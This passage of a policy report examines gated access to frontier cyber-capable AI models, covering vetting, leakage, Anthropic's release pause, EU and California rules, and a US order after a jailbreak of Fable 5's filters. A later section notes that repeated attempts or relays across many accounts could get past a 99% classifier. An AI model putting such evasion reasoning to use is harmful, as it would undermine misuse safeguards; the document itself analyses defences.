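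Supporters of gates reply that the alternatives are worse, because blocking everyone shuts out defenders and releasing the capability to everyone excludes no attackers. OpenAI argues for "controlled acceleration", getting advanced capabilities to trusted defenders quickly while keeping safeguards and monitoring in place. The extra flaws that Glasswing members disclosed suggest that at least some defenders make good use of early access.

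This is a strong argument against open release, which would give everyone on the internet access. Even the worse of the two leakage rates above gives access to only 1,200 outsiders. It is a weaker argument for any particular gate, because companies could also admit fewer people, wait until they have measured leakage, or let customers use the model's results without using the model. Anthropic already does the last with Claude Security, a product built on Mythos 5.1 that scans a business customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. A criminal with a stolen login to such a product would have a much less flexible tool than Mythos itself.

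Under a safety framework, a company is supposed to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, not whether it is lower than under open release. A gate can stop 99% of attackers and still leave too much risk if the other 1% could cause a catastrophe. The two questions become harder to separate when companies take their competitors into account. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements in some circumstances if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, and Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

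Gates also make strict public filters easier to justify, a benefit this comparison leaves out. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cyber requests and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work. Anthropic would have been under more pressure to loosen those filters if legitimate users had no other way to get help. A gate can therefore reduce J, the number of people who get past the public filters, even though it creates a new risk of leakage.

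### Anthropic pauses general release

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause doesn't withdraw Fable 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier.

Anthropic's decision to hold back a product it could have sold counts against the cynical view that a company will always find a way to call its safeguards sufficient. The decision also fits the two-version design, in which Fable and Mythos share the same model. Anyone who gets past Fable's filters has much of what the vetting is supposed to protect, without stealing an account or lying on an application, so better identity checks can't compensate for filters that are too weak.

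But the pause could also make gates more important. It applies to general release, so a company might still offer a new model to vetted users. Those users would be the only outsiders with the model, which would make their accounts more valuable to thieves. The public would have no official access, so people who would have settled for the filtered version might look for a reseller instead. Anthropic will have to decide for itself when the filters have improved enough, much as it already judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

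### What do the EU and California require?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the clearest official endorsement of restricted access. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under the Code, companies with the most capable models must identify serious risks, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and proceed only if the risk stays within that limit. Its examples of safety measures include staged access, such as opening a model's API only to vetted users at first and admitting more people as evidence comes in.

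A company can therefore use a gate as part of its case to European regulators. The Code doesn't prescribe a particular identity check or a maximum leakage rate, but companies must keep monitoring a model after release and report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model. The theft of a model's parameters would clearly count, but a customer's stolen login probably wouldn't if nobody had yet used it to cause harm. Many leaks could therefore be missing from the official reports.

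California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, instead requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which partly overlaps with its Preparedness Framework, to comply with both the California law and the EU Code. Anthropic has a similar document, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

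Under the California law, a company that ignores its own promises risks state penalties. This is useful only if the promises are specific. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to use appropriate access controls than one to review every approved account once a year.

### The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has gone further by forcing a restriction on Anthropic's models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered such a model too dangerous for all but a handful of organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models described their cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

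According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive. Export controls are rules on which goods and technology people may send abroad or share with foreigners. The government issued the directive because of a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5.

The order affected both the vetted and public versions, although the jailbreak concerned the public filters. This complicates the idea that a gate separates safe users from unsafe ones. Anthropic knew far more about the organisations using Mythos 5 than about ordinary Fable users, and those organisations could already use Mythos 5's cyber abilities without a jailbreak. They still lost access, as did the allied governments and businesses that Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

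Both models were back by 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic had added a new classifier to Fable 5 that blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. The restriction therefore ended after Anthropic changed the public filters. Stricter vetting of Mythos users would not have stopped a jailbreak that worked for ordinary customers.

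A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts may still let a persistent attacker through, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier may block the same trick every time. Account monitoring should also detect dozens of blocked requests in a row, unless the attacker uses a relay to spread them over many accounts.

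Anthropic could carry out the order three days after launch because it controls access to its models, but the order was broad. A narrower one might have let identified defenders keep their access while Anthropic repaired the public filters. A verified-access programme gives a government the information it would need to write such an order. In June 2026 only a small group used Mythos, so exempting them would have been easy. Now that individuals can apply too, the government would have to trust Anthropic's vetting of a much larger and less familiar group.

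Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access, its strictest gate, with the US government. Officials may know things that Anthropic can't easily check, such as whether an applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service. This also gives the US government influence over who can use these models to test power grids, banks and aircraft, including in other countries. A foreign utility that wants access must accept that the US government will know it applied.
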